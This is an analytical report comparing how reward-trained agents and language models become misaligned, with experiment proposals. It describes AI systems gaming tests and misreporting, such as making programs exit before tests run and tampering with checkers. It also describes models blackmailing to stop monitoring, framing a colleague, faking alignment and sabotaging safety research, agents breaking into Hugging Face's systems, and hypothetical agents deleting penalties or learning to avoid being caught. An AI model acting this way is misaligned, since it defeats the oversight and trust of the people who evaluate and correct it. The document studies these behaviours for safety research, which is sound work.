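Homeostasis may make an agent safer even without sympathy, because its needs have an upper limit. In one of Yoshida and Man's worlds, the ideal energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy, and the reward is 100 times the fall in the drive. A meal adds 0.1 energy, so an agent at −0.1 gains 1 point by eating, while an agent at 0 loses 1 point. Pihlakas and Pyykkö built eight test environments around this and related ideas in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, published in 2024. They test whether agents keep maximising a need they have already met, neglect one objective for another, ignore safety constraints or use up a resource that others depend on.

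These tests measure restraint, which is easy to mistake for concern. An agent may leave food for another only because it loses points for overeating, and it would have no reason to bring food to an agent that had none. Its restraint depends on the penalty, just as sharing depended on the coupling. A bounded need also doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, since an agent trying to keep its energy at 0 for years might still hoard food or keep rivals away from the food.

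Self-other overlap training works on a network's internal activations instead of its reward. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu et al., 2024) adds a training term that pushes a network to process information about itself and about others in similar ways, an idea taken from neuroscience research on empathy. In a simple game where a reinforcement learning agent could mislead a rival, agents with this training behaved less deceptively. The paper also tests the method on three language models, in scenarios where a burglar asks which room to search and the scenario gives the model a reason to send him to the wrong one. The smallest model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%.

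The overlap term was no longer applied when the language models answered, so the change outlasted the training that caused it. But the models' weights were fixed by then, as the Possessor's would be if it had a habit of passing food, and further training that rewarded deception might undo the effect. The scenarios also measure honesty, which can conflict with concern. For example, a model that truthfully tells a burglar where the valuables are has become less deceptive but no kinder to their owner.

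## The same questions asked of language models

Byrnes thinks that today's language models behave fairly decently because they imitate people, and that we can infer little from this about how a system that learns from reward alone would behave. If he is right, a language model should behave less decently as more of its training comes from reward. Developers now train language models heavily on reward, and several groups have tested how this affects the models' behavior.

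### From human text to conduct

Pretraining, the imitative stage of a language model's training, adjusts the weights to maximise

sum over all words of log P(word | the words before it).

Byrnes gives the example of a language model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, though it has never received a reward for keeping warm. If developers connect the model to tools that carry out what it writes, the same prediction produces an action that looks like pursuing a goal.

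In his ice cream example, someone who watches a man queue learns what queueing leads to but doesn't acquire a desire to queue. A language model differs because learning from text how people behave gives it a tendency to produce that behaviour.

Reinforcement learning changes the same probabilities, but it works on words the model itself has produced. For each word in an attempt, a simple policy-gradient method tries to increase

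advantage × log P(word the model chose | the words before it).

Reward can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a model with random weights would write any particular 20-word sentence about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would almost never produce anything worth rewarding. A pretrained model writes sensible sentences from the start, and reward then makes some of them more likely.

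A model that starts near human conduct can still behave badly. Byrnes gives the example of Sydney, the Bing chatbot of early 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. He says its developers trained it purely by imitation, and that it misbehaved in recognisably human ways. The text used to train language models also includes the words of criminals, fictional villains and hostile aliens. Some researchers think that later training mostly selects one of the many characters in that text. If so, the model's behaviour depends on which character the reward favours.

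### How much is still imitation?

The dispute over reward training is mainly about reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with automatic tests, and receives a reward when its answer passes. Before answering, it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought.

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that language models still get their capabilities mostly from imitation. He accepts that RLVR makes them far more useful. His claim is about how much of the work each kind of training does, and he illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose that pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and RLVR raises it from there to 90%. We can measure each contribution in bits:

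bits = log₂(probability after training / probability before training).

Pretraining contributes about 322 bits and RLVR about 10, even though only RLVR makes the model reliable enough to use.

Byrnes also points out that chains of thought are still mostly readable. RLVR generally rewards the answer, not the wording of the reasoning, so he would expect the wording to drift towards gibberish if reward had shaped most of the model. Critics reply that readable text can accompany new kinds of internal computation, much as a mathematician can write down a new idea in familiar words. Byrnes agrees this happens to some extent but thinks a complete transformation of the computation would be visible in the text.

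The experiments he cites compare models before and after RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave the base model, which had not been through RLVR, up to about a thousand tries at each problem. It could generally solve the problems that the RLVR-trained model solved. A model that succeeds on only 0.5% of its attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand, so this result fits the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable. Karan and Du (2025) used a more elaborate way of sampling answers from the base model, with no further training, and it performed about as well as the RLVR-trained model. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined the models' internals and concluded that reward mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning strategies it already has, such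 as going back to an earlier step.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. It then solved some tasks every time, although the original model had failed them on every attempt. Byrnes doubts that this proves the model learned anything wholly new. If a task takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. Raising the success rate per step to 95% would raise the success rate for the whole task to 36%. The model would seem to have gained a new ability when it had only become more reliable at each step. Byrnes accepts that Liu and colleagues may be right, but he also warns that all these studies used older open models, so their results may not apply to the most capable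 systems of 2026.

A more damaging objection for alignment is that, even if Byrnes is right about capabilities, reward training could be a tiny part of what made a model and still determine what it tries to do. Most of what pretraining stores, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, has no bearing on whether a model is safe, and a model's goals might take very little information to specify. By the formula above, picking one disposition out of a thousand that the model can already imitate takes only about 10 bits, the amount that Byrnes's own example assigns to RLVR.

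Byrnes calls this a reasonable position, but adds that pretraining also supplies goal-like behaviour, as in the coat example. So the dispute over capabilities can't settle the question about values. Settling it requires experiments that train a model on reward and then test how it behaves in other settings.

### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

Researchers on language models usually call specification gaming "reward hacking". In a typical case, a model makes a program exit before the tests run, so that the checker records a pass. The training reward is faulty here, unlike in CoinRun. A further question is what else changes in a model that has learned to cheat.

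Betley and colleagues (2025) had already found that narrow training can have broad effects. They trained models to imitate insecure code, and the models went on to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training used no reward, so imitation can also make a model misaligned.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect after reinforcement learning. They worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and used coding environments from its real training. The models learned about hacks either from hints in the prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers that researchers add to the training text. Models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research.

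Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still hacks, but the hacking no longer leads to other kinds of misconduct.

Inoculation makes sense if cheating spreads to other bad behavior through associations in human text. In Brown and Young's maze agents, training on a red cross also raised the value of other red things, because the network represented them similarly. A language model may represent cheating as something that bad people do, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthens other things that bad people do. If the prompt says cheating is allowed, the model can cheat without acting like a bad person. An agent that learned from scratch would lack these associations, so its cheating wouldn't spread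 this way, but it would also have no idea of a decent character to fall back on.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, along with hints about how to cheat. An honest solution would therefore usually fail. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem instead of using a critic. In its simplest form,

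advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the group.

If two attempts out of eight pass and earn 1 point each, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Once every attempt passes by cheating, all the advantages are 0 and learning stops.

An automated auditor then put the models into situations that invited misconduct. In one test, a model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a system for detecting misaligned AI. The five runs that had learned to cheat without inoculation had combined scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Inoculated models also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

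Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. When questioned, the model endorsed this view, even under pressure. After it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, a range that did not overlap with the scores of the other group's five runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so a separation this complete would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

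The documents did work when they taught a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, and it reasoned that way more often after learning to cheat. They suspect that a few hundred million words of documents can add an association but can't override one learned in pretraining. Their results come from one model and one environment, so other models may respond differently. Still, the results show that a model's stated attitude to cheating can be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change it.

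The UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two sizes each of two open model families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. When the models knew about the hacks only from synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models didn't. The table gives misconduct rates for the four Olmo runs.

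| Run | Average over six tests | Blackmail to stop monitoring | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model works as a trading assistant and can invent a legal violation by a human manager, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. This test contributes 65/6, or 10.8, of the 12.8 percentage points in the first row, so "broad misalignment" overstates how widely that model misbehaves. The two runs of the same model also differ by 26 points on this test, so a single run is weak evidence.

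Inoculation didn't clearly help in these experiments. The prompt that invited the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues say the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to draw firm conclusions.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a varied set of coding tasks and left them to discover the hacks without hints or documents. Both models discovered them, and both also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. But on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, the rates of misconduct stayed near zero. Telling a model during training that cheating was evil should have strengthened the association between cheating and bad character, but it made no difference.

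| Study | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Misconduct beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's models | Hints or documents | Broad |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, and documents in some runs | Broad, unless inoculated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Inconsistent, mostly in one or two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Their own exploration | Almost none |

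The pattern suggests that hints and documents contribute to the spread, perhaps by teaching the model to think of reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation. But the studies also used different models and tasks, and Kimi and GPT-OSS had already been through their developers' training. Still, Yudelson and Ivanov made both models broadly misaligned by training them to imitate bad examples, the method Betley and colleagues had used.

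Publication bias may also distort the evidence. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed and were never published. Lists of specification gaming examples have the same bias.

### What inoculation leaves behind

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation on two small Qwen models that solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the checking program. They cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculating sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. Inoculation therefore works well if the sentence is left out when the models are used, but the tendency to cheat remains and now depends on the prompt.

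*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. A developer who tests an inoculated model with ordinary prompts might find nothing wrong, but a user whose request happened to resemble the training prompt could bring the cheating back. Similarly, the CoinRun agents that ran to the wall seemed sound until someone moved the coin.

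### Do language models pursue the grade?

*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an early example of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. In a test, Gopher had to ask for any unknown values before evaluating an expression. When an expression contained no unknowns, it still asked a redundant question. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, rather than to ask only when it needed to.

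OpenAI has tested something closer to Turner's question about whether agents want reward. Its researchers train two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented facts. In one set, the program that grades the model's code rewards a compact way of writing loops called a list comprehension, while European law requires ordinary loops. In the other set, the grader and the law swap preferences. The measure is

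grader gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the law requires them.

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 45%, the gap is 0.25, and the model leans towards the grader. A model that followed the law would have a negative gap. A model that ignored both and used list comprehensions in, say, 60% of its programs either way would have a gap of 0. The design separates following the grader from following the law, which usually go together, just as moving the coin separated reaching the coin from reaching the end wall.

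OpenAI applied the test to successive versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which such training made a model favour hints about reward over direct instructions. In separate work, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models also reasoned more about how they might be graded or overseen, even in games.

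These results are the best evidence so far that reward training can make a language model care about reward, or at least pay attention to it. They also fit Turner's revised view, since a language model's pretraining data includes information about graders and a maze agent has no such information. But the model loses almost nothing by choosing one kind of loop over another, so even a weak preference could produce a large gap, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would give up the task itself for the reward. The method also depends on synthetic documents, which had unexpected effects in Jose and Stastny's work, although those documents were meant to override an old association and OpenAI's only have to teach new facts.

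A model that seeks reward needn't be malicious, either. In a comment under Yudelson and Ivanov's post, one of the OpenAI researchers describes a model from this line of work as fairly reward-seeking but reports finding no sign of the villainous persona that Betley and colleagues' training produces. Yudelson and Ivanov's models didn't search hard for reward in unfamiliar settings. In one maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that computed the reward, but they usually didn't look for it. The models seem to have learned a collection of tricks without any general drive to use them.

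### The July 2026 incident

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older agents, which found their hacks by accident, with recent language models that reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. An incident in July 2026 fits this description of recent models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

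Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents seemed interested mainly in finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked and less in stealing the answers.

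This could mean that the agents valued a high score for its own sake, or that they saw passing the evaluation as their task and pursued it by any means they could find. Many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. Byrnes would call the agents ruthless in either case, but they would be reward optimizers in Turner's sense only if they valued the score for its own sake.

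The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't show whether reward training caused this interest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants future investigators to answer, including whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

### Does the protection last?

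On an optimistic reading, imitation gives a language model a character that reward training alters only in places. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat habitually but did not turn against people. Where cheating did spread to other behavior, a sentence in the prompt permitting it was sometimes enough to stop the spread, which works only because the model understands what permission means. Brown and Young's maze agents learned little from a new goal when they were already succeeding at it, and reward training may likewise do little to change a language model that already solves its problems honestly.

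Byrnes takes the pessimistic view that imitation supplies some niceness and reward training dilutes it. He argues that if a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already produced obvious cheating, a larger amount is likely to do worse. Some arithmetic supports him, at least where cheating earns more reward than honest work. If a model tries to cheat once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it ever cheats and gets rewarded for it is about 10% in a training run of 1,000 attempts, but over 99.99% in a run of 100,000. Each reward then makes the next attempt to cheat more likely, so a low starting rate helps only if training is short. The starting rate also seems to vary a great deal between models. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without hints or documents, whereas their own models found the first ones easily.

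Developers can try to renew the protection by training a model's character again between rounds of reward training. Some participants in the debate think this is more likely than not to work. Byrnes replies that character training relies on human text, in which people who say they will be honest usually go on to be honest. If people in that text always lied after saying they would be honest, the same training would produce a liar. The further reward training moves a model from its pretraining, the less reason we have to expect a promise of honesty to lead to honest behaviour.

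He applies the argument most strongly to a system that keeps learning and invents whole new fields of science. Such a system would need some test of which new ideas to keep, and he expects that test to act as an objective that eventually outweighs everything the system learned from people. He also thinks language models can't learn in this way, so he sees the danger mainly in brain-like AGI. In his view, a language model would become dangerous in the same way only if it turned into something similar.

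The evidence supports part of the pessimistic reading more strongly than the whole. OpenAI's tests indicate that attention to grading grew during reward training. Dilution also predicts that kindness or honesty in unrelated situations will fall steadily as the same model receives more reward training, but none of the studies measured this.

### Why this does not compare the two paradigms

The results from language models can't be compared with those from mazes and platform games to decide which kind of system did worse, because the percentages have no common scale. One Olmo model framed its colleague 65% of the time. Koch and colleagues' maze agent chose the yellow object 89% of the time, but that choice harmed nobody, and the agent had no way to frame anyone.

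The experiments also test different failures. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the studies of cheating, the experimenters rewarded the wrong behaviour on purpose and looked at what else changed. A fair comparison would have to give both kinds of system a correct reward, or give both a reward with the same fault.

| Difference | Small reinforcement learning agents | Language models |
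|---|---|---|
| Scale | 4.8 million parameters in Brown and Young's agents | 70 billion in Jose and Stastny's model |
| Before reward training | Random weights | Human text, then the developer's own training |
| Reward training | 200 million steps in CoinRun | 24 updates in Jose and Stastny's standard run |
| Critic | Present in PPO | Absent in GRPO |
| Measure | Which object the agent reaches | Another model's judgement of a transcript |
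| Repetition | 298 agents in Brown and Young's study | Four or five runs per condition |

Some of these differences make language models look worse than they would in a fair test, and others make them look better. A more capable system can misbehave in more ways, so the same flaw in its values can lead to more kinds of bad behaviour. But a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a CoinRun agent can't do. Its training text may include descriptions of the test. If the judge is also a language model, as in Jose and Stastny's work, the judge's errors affect the result too.

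Golechha and colleagues propose that a system researchers study in place of a future one should come about in roughly the same way, because only then can researchers expect the two to represent things similarly. By this standard, a language model is a reasonable stand-in for later language models but a weak one for brain-like AGI, which would learn its concepts and goals without human text to imitate. The small agents come about in roughly the right way, but they are too simple to represent people at all.

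Results from reinforcement learning agents and language models are hard to compare even when the same method is used on both. Self-other overlap training reduced deception in both, but the tasks were very different. A larger improvement in one could come from the task, the size of the network or its initial training, and researchers would have to vary one of these at a time to find out which.

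## Experiments that could compare the two paradigms

A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same reward and score them on the same scale. Byrnes's position implies that agents trained on reward alone will be harder to align than language models. A sceptic could answer that the paradigm matters less than the details of training, such as which situations it covers and what it includes besides the reward.

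Five experiments could help compare the two paradigms. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested parts of some of them in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), and other parts come from earlier experiments. The combinations are new. Most of the predictions are inferences from the two positions, and Byrnes and his critics might not accept all of them.

### Measuring alignment difficulty

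Alignment difficulty covers at least three things that an experimenter can measure:

- The intended-goal rate is the share of competent agents that pursue the intended goal when a test separates it from the proxy goals.
- Predictability is how well someone who knows only an agent's training can forecast its choices.
- The correction cost is how much extra training or human feedback it takes to replace a wrong goal with the intended one.

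To measure the intended-goal rate, experimenters would train many copies of an agent from different random weights. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent behaved well in training, still shows its skills in the test, and scores near the maximum on some non-trivial task other than the intended one. If 40 of 100 agents pursue the intended goal, 45 pursue a proxy goal and 15 act incompetently, the 15 count as failures of skill and the rate is 40 out of 85, or 47%.

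Estimating precisely how often agents pursue the intended goal requires many agents. If 8 out of 20 competent agents pursue it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. Four or five runs per condition, as in some of the language-model studies, would be enough to detect only very large differences.

Predictability needs a scale that works for different tasks:

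predictability = (error of guessing − error of forecast) / (error of guessing − lowest possible error).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is the best a forecast can do. The latent policy gradients of Brown and Young score about 0.79. A system can have a low intended-goal rate and still be predictable. For example, anyone who has watched one CoinRun agent run past the coin has a good idea what the next one will do, so a developer can prepare for that mistake.

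Correcting an agent can require very little human feedback. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved. Its algorithm then produced two hypotheses about the true reward function, and a person could identify the right one by choosing between two images. That single bit of information was enough because the agent had already encountered levels in which the hypotheses differed. Finding such levels may be the hard part in a less familiar world.

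Experimenters comparing the two paradigms should count human judgements and corrective levels instead of training steps, since one update of a large language model is very different from one step in a maze. They should also retest the agent in situations unlike the corrective levels, because Brown and Young's agents kept some of their old preferences after retraining.

### One ambiguous task for three agents

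Suppose DreamerV3, a PPO agent and a language model each control a hospital robot in a simple grid world. The robot gets 1 point for bringing medicine to a patient, who lies in the bed by the window in every training level. In the test, the patient is in a different bed. The language model reads the grid as text and trains with PPO on the same reward. It should be a base model, so that its only earlier training is on human text. Each agent trains until it succeeds in 95% of new levels with the patient in the bed by the window, so all three start the test about equally skilled.

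A second version has the same levels, but meaningless symbols replace the patient, the medicine and the window. This should make little difference to an agent that started from random weights, because it had no prior information about patients. The language model has learned from human text that medicine is for patients and not for beds, so the difference between its intended-goal rates in the two versions measures what that text contributes.

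On Byrnes's view, the language model should usually find the patient in the first version and do no better than the other agents in the second. For example, it might succeed 90% of the time with the patient and 30% with the symbols, while both other agents stay near 30% in each version. The sceptic would expect a much smaller gap between the language model and the other agents, either because reward training teaches the language model to go to the window too, or because the other agents find the patient just as often.

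Hubinger proposed the basic test, in which several simple goals explain the reward equally well during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. The CoinRun experiments later used this design. He also suggested letting a language model act in an environment, inferring its objective from its behaviour, and comparing it with an agent trained directly on the reward. The three-way comparison and the version with symbols are new in this report.

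The same experiment could test whether agents pursue reward itself. A post by Redwood Research points out that an AI that pursues reward, one with a bundle of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training favours. To tell such motives apart, Hubinger proposes including the previous reward in what the agent observes and altering that number during the test. If the hospital robot changes course to raise the altered number, it has learned to take its goal from the reward signal, whereas if it keeps going to the window, the goal is in its weights.

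The main confound is incompetence. DreamerV3 might go to the window because it can't plan a route to the other beds. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models on new tasks that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways, and the models consistently failed. One model that had learned from Push-T, a task about pushing a T-shaped block, did poorly on Avoid-T, which needs only ordinary navigation in the same world. Experimenters should therefore include levels in which the bed by the window is missing, and exclude any agent that can't reach the patient in those levels.

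A difference between DreamerV3 and the PPO agent would also be hard to attribute to DreamerV3's world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its policy alone. The guarantee becomes trivial for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovered a model from the learned values of a model-free agent. The agent had trained on only four target positions in MountainCar, a task about driving up a hill, and the recovered model matched the real physics with a normalised error of 0.0067. Neither result covers a PPO agent with one goal, but they show that a model-free agent can still learn how its world works.

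### Different amounts of imitation

Byrnes attributes the decent behavior of language models to imitation. Experimenters could test this by varying how much agents learn by imitation before they all receive the same reward training. This design is original to this report.

Experimenters would record people playing the hospital game, including levels where the patient is not by the window. Groups of identical networks would learn to copy 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these episodes, then train on the original levels, where the patient is always by the window. The experimenters would measure the intended-goal rate at intervals during this training. They should repeat the experiment with a faulty reward, such as one with a small bonus for stopping at the window, because a correct reward would do little to change an agent that already finds the patient.

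Byrnes's view implies that more imitation will raise the rate and that reward training will then lower it. The sceptic would expect the rate to level off, since an agent that already succeeds has little left to learn. Only long runs can distinguish these predictions. If the rate starts at 90% and each million steps removes 2% of what remains, it falls to 74% after 10 million steps and 12% after 100 million. A rate that fell to 74% and then levelled off would be the same at 10 million steps.

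Unfortunately, the recordings provide more than an example to copy, because they also show that the patient can be in other beds. More generally, if a robot has four possible moves, a recording of 20 moves can carry up to 40 bits of information, whereas learning whether an attempt succeeded provides at most 1. A commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* similarly says that language models can learn something from every token (a word or part of a word) when they imitate but need orders of magnitude more tokens when they learn from reward.

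One more group of agents could learn from the recordings without copying them, to separate the effect of imitation from the effect of extra information. DreamerV3's world model would learn to predict what happens in each episode, while its actor would train only on reward. In Byrnes's ice cream example, someone who watches a man queue gains knowledge but no new desire, so Byrnes should predict that these agents will know about the other beds and still go to the window. If they go to the patient as often as the agents that copied people, the improvement is explained by the extra information rather than by imitation.

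### More search with the same weights

Studies of MuZero have measured how well it plans but not whether it plans towards the intended goal. The next experiment would test this by training MuZero on an ambiguous task, freezing its weights, and increasing the number of simulations it runs before each move. Any change in its behaviour would then come from the extra search.

The task should be one where extra search clearly helps, such as a small version of Go. Suppose a player wins by controlling most of a marked area, which is always in the top left corner during training. In the test, the marked area is somewhere else. The experimenters record how much of the marked area and how much of the top left corner the agent controls at 1, 10, 50, 200 and 800 simulations per move.

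Schrittwieser and colleagues already varied search in this way, giving MuZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go after training it with about 0.1 seconds, and Hamrick and colleagues did the same in other games. Both groups measured playing strength. Hubinger asked how a trained planner would behave in unfamiliar situations, and proposed comparing the reward a model-based agent has learned to predict with the true reward. The new part of the experiment described here is measuring how much the agent pursues a proxy goal at each search budget.

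*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) suggests a way search could make the problem worse. MuZero's value estimates become less accurate the further it looks ahead, but its search reduces the error by averaging many of them. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share. Suppose that each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.6, and that every estimate also overrates the old corner by 0.3. The average of 36 estimates has a random error of only 0.1, but it still overrates the corner by 0.3. Random error often outweighs the bias in a single estimate, but after averaging, the bias will usually decide the move. The agent would then pursue the corner more consistently, although its values had not changed.

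This fits Byrnes's view, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes a related prediction about better world models. The sceptic can hope that longer searches will more often reach the end of the game, where the agent may correctly predict that holding the corner does not win the game. The agent would then pursue the corner less as the search budget grows.

These experiments could also use language models. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added a learned critic to a language model, froze the weights and varied the search from 1 to 128 simulations. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 30% to 56%. The same procedure would work on a task with a proxy goal.

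*SpecBench* (2026), the closest existing result, tracked reward hacking in coding agents as they searched for better programs. The typical amount of hacking never fell to zero, and the severe cases often got worse. The paper attributes this to longer searches giving agents more chances both to improve the program properly and to find something that only satisfies the tests. This favours Byrnes's prediction, but the fault in *SpecBench* is in the tests, whereas in the Go experiment the reward is correct and the learned goal may be wrong.

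MuZero's actor is the main confound because it keeps the search close to familiar moves, as He and colleagues found. If the results don't change with the search budget, the reason might be that the search never included a move towards the new mark. A rise in proxy behaviour could also come from model error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that search can repeatedly pick branches simply because a biased model overestimates their value.

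Replacing the learned parts one at a time would help to locate the cause.

| Source of next positions | Source of rewards during search | If pursuit of the corner grows with search, the likely cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Learned predictions | Any of the learned parts |
| Real rules | Learned predictions | The predicted rewards, the critic or the actor |
| Real rules | Real rules | The critic or the actor |
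| Real rules, with all moves equally likely at first | Real rules | The critic |

### A penalty that the agent can remove

Byrnes argues that a capable agent might delete a penalty before ever receiving it. Researchers could use a toy world to test whether any existing kind of agent does this.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but can change the numbers that set the reward for each. A standard agent's best policy is to set both rewards to 1 and then collect both, so it gains reward directly by tampering. The version with a penalty that has never been triggered is new to this report, and tampering in it brings no immediate gain.

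The agent moves boxes in a small warehouse. In preliminary training, the experimenters repeatedly add and remove penalties for entering tiles of various colours, and let the agent see how each change affects its later behaviour. If the agent can't learn how the penalties affect its behaviour, the experimenters can write the learning rule into its world model by hand. Hubinger listed the related question of whether one can get a system to model its own training process.

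The test introduces a penalty for blocking the fire exit, which the agent has never done, and a switch that deletes the penalty but takes 1 point from the agent. Of two control switches, one does nothing and the other deletes a penalty for something the agent has no reason to do. The test measures how much more often the agent uses the relevant switch than the control switches before it has received the penalty. An agent that presses switches from habit or curiosity will use all three.

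On Byrnes's view, an agent that plans with its present critic should delete the penalty as soon as it can foresee how the penalty will change its behaviour. A PPO agent, which doesn't plan unless it happens to learn how, should show no preference among the switches. The sceptic might expect the critic to generalise from earlier penalties and so rate blocking the exit as bad before the agent has tried it. An experiment could also check the correction cost implied by the earlier arithmetic for the warehouse robot, where four penalties are enough to remove the reason for deleting the rule.

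A language model could play a text version, in which it reads about the penalty and can edit the file that contains it. It would probably leave the file alone if it imitates a conscientious employee. If it deleted the penalty as often as the planning agent did, Byrnes's contrast between the paradigms would look weaker.

The difficulty with this design is that the experimenters have to give the agent access to its reward function, and perhaps knowledge about itself too. Deletion would show that the mechanism works in a real program, but not that agents would acquire the necessary knowledge by themselves. A failure to delete would be more informative if other tests had first confirmed that the agent could predict how a penalty would affect it.

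### Harm that nobody rewards or punishes

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that penalties for bad behaviour teach an agent not to get caught, because overseers miss some violations. If MuZero can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue, he expects a far more capable agent to learn an exception for unobserved violations, even though a rule without the exception would be simpler.

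We can test this with the hospital robot. In training, the shortest route often runs through a second patient's water jug. One group of agents gets a penalty if a visible camera records the jug falling. In a second group, a probe reads the agent's world model and triggers the penalty when the agent expects to knock over the jug, with or without a camera. This probe-based penalty is a simple non-behaviourist reward. A third group gets no penalty.

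The test has no cameras, and the experimenters freeze the weights. The robot can choose between two equally long routes, one of which goes through the jug. The reward favours neither, so an agent that doesn't care about the jug should knock it over about half the time if the experimenters randomise which side the jug is on. In 200 episodes, chance would usually give between 86 and 114 spills. An agent that has learned to avoid the harm should cause far fewer. The experimenters can then lengthen the harmless route to see how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid knocking over the jug.

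The agent must not observe the number of spills. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) similarly scored agents with a hidden performance measure that reflected the designer's true preferences.

On Byrnes's view, agents penalised by camera should spill the jug about as often as agents with no penalty, and the probe should reduce spills even when nobody is watching. The sceptic would expect near-complete surveillance to produce a general dislike of spills. Training with cameras in 50%, 90% and 99% of levels would help decide between these views, because the sceptic's prediction is most plausible at 99%, while Byrnes's argument requires only that some violations go unpunished. Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model, with one reward based only on its answer and another based on both its answer and its internal activations.

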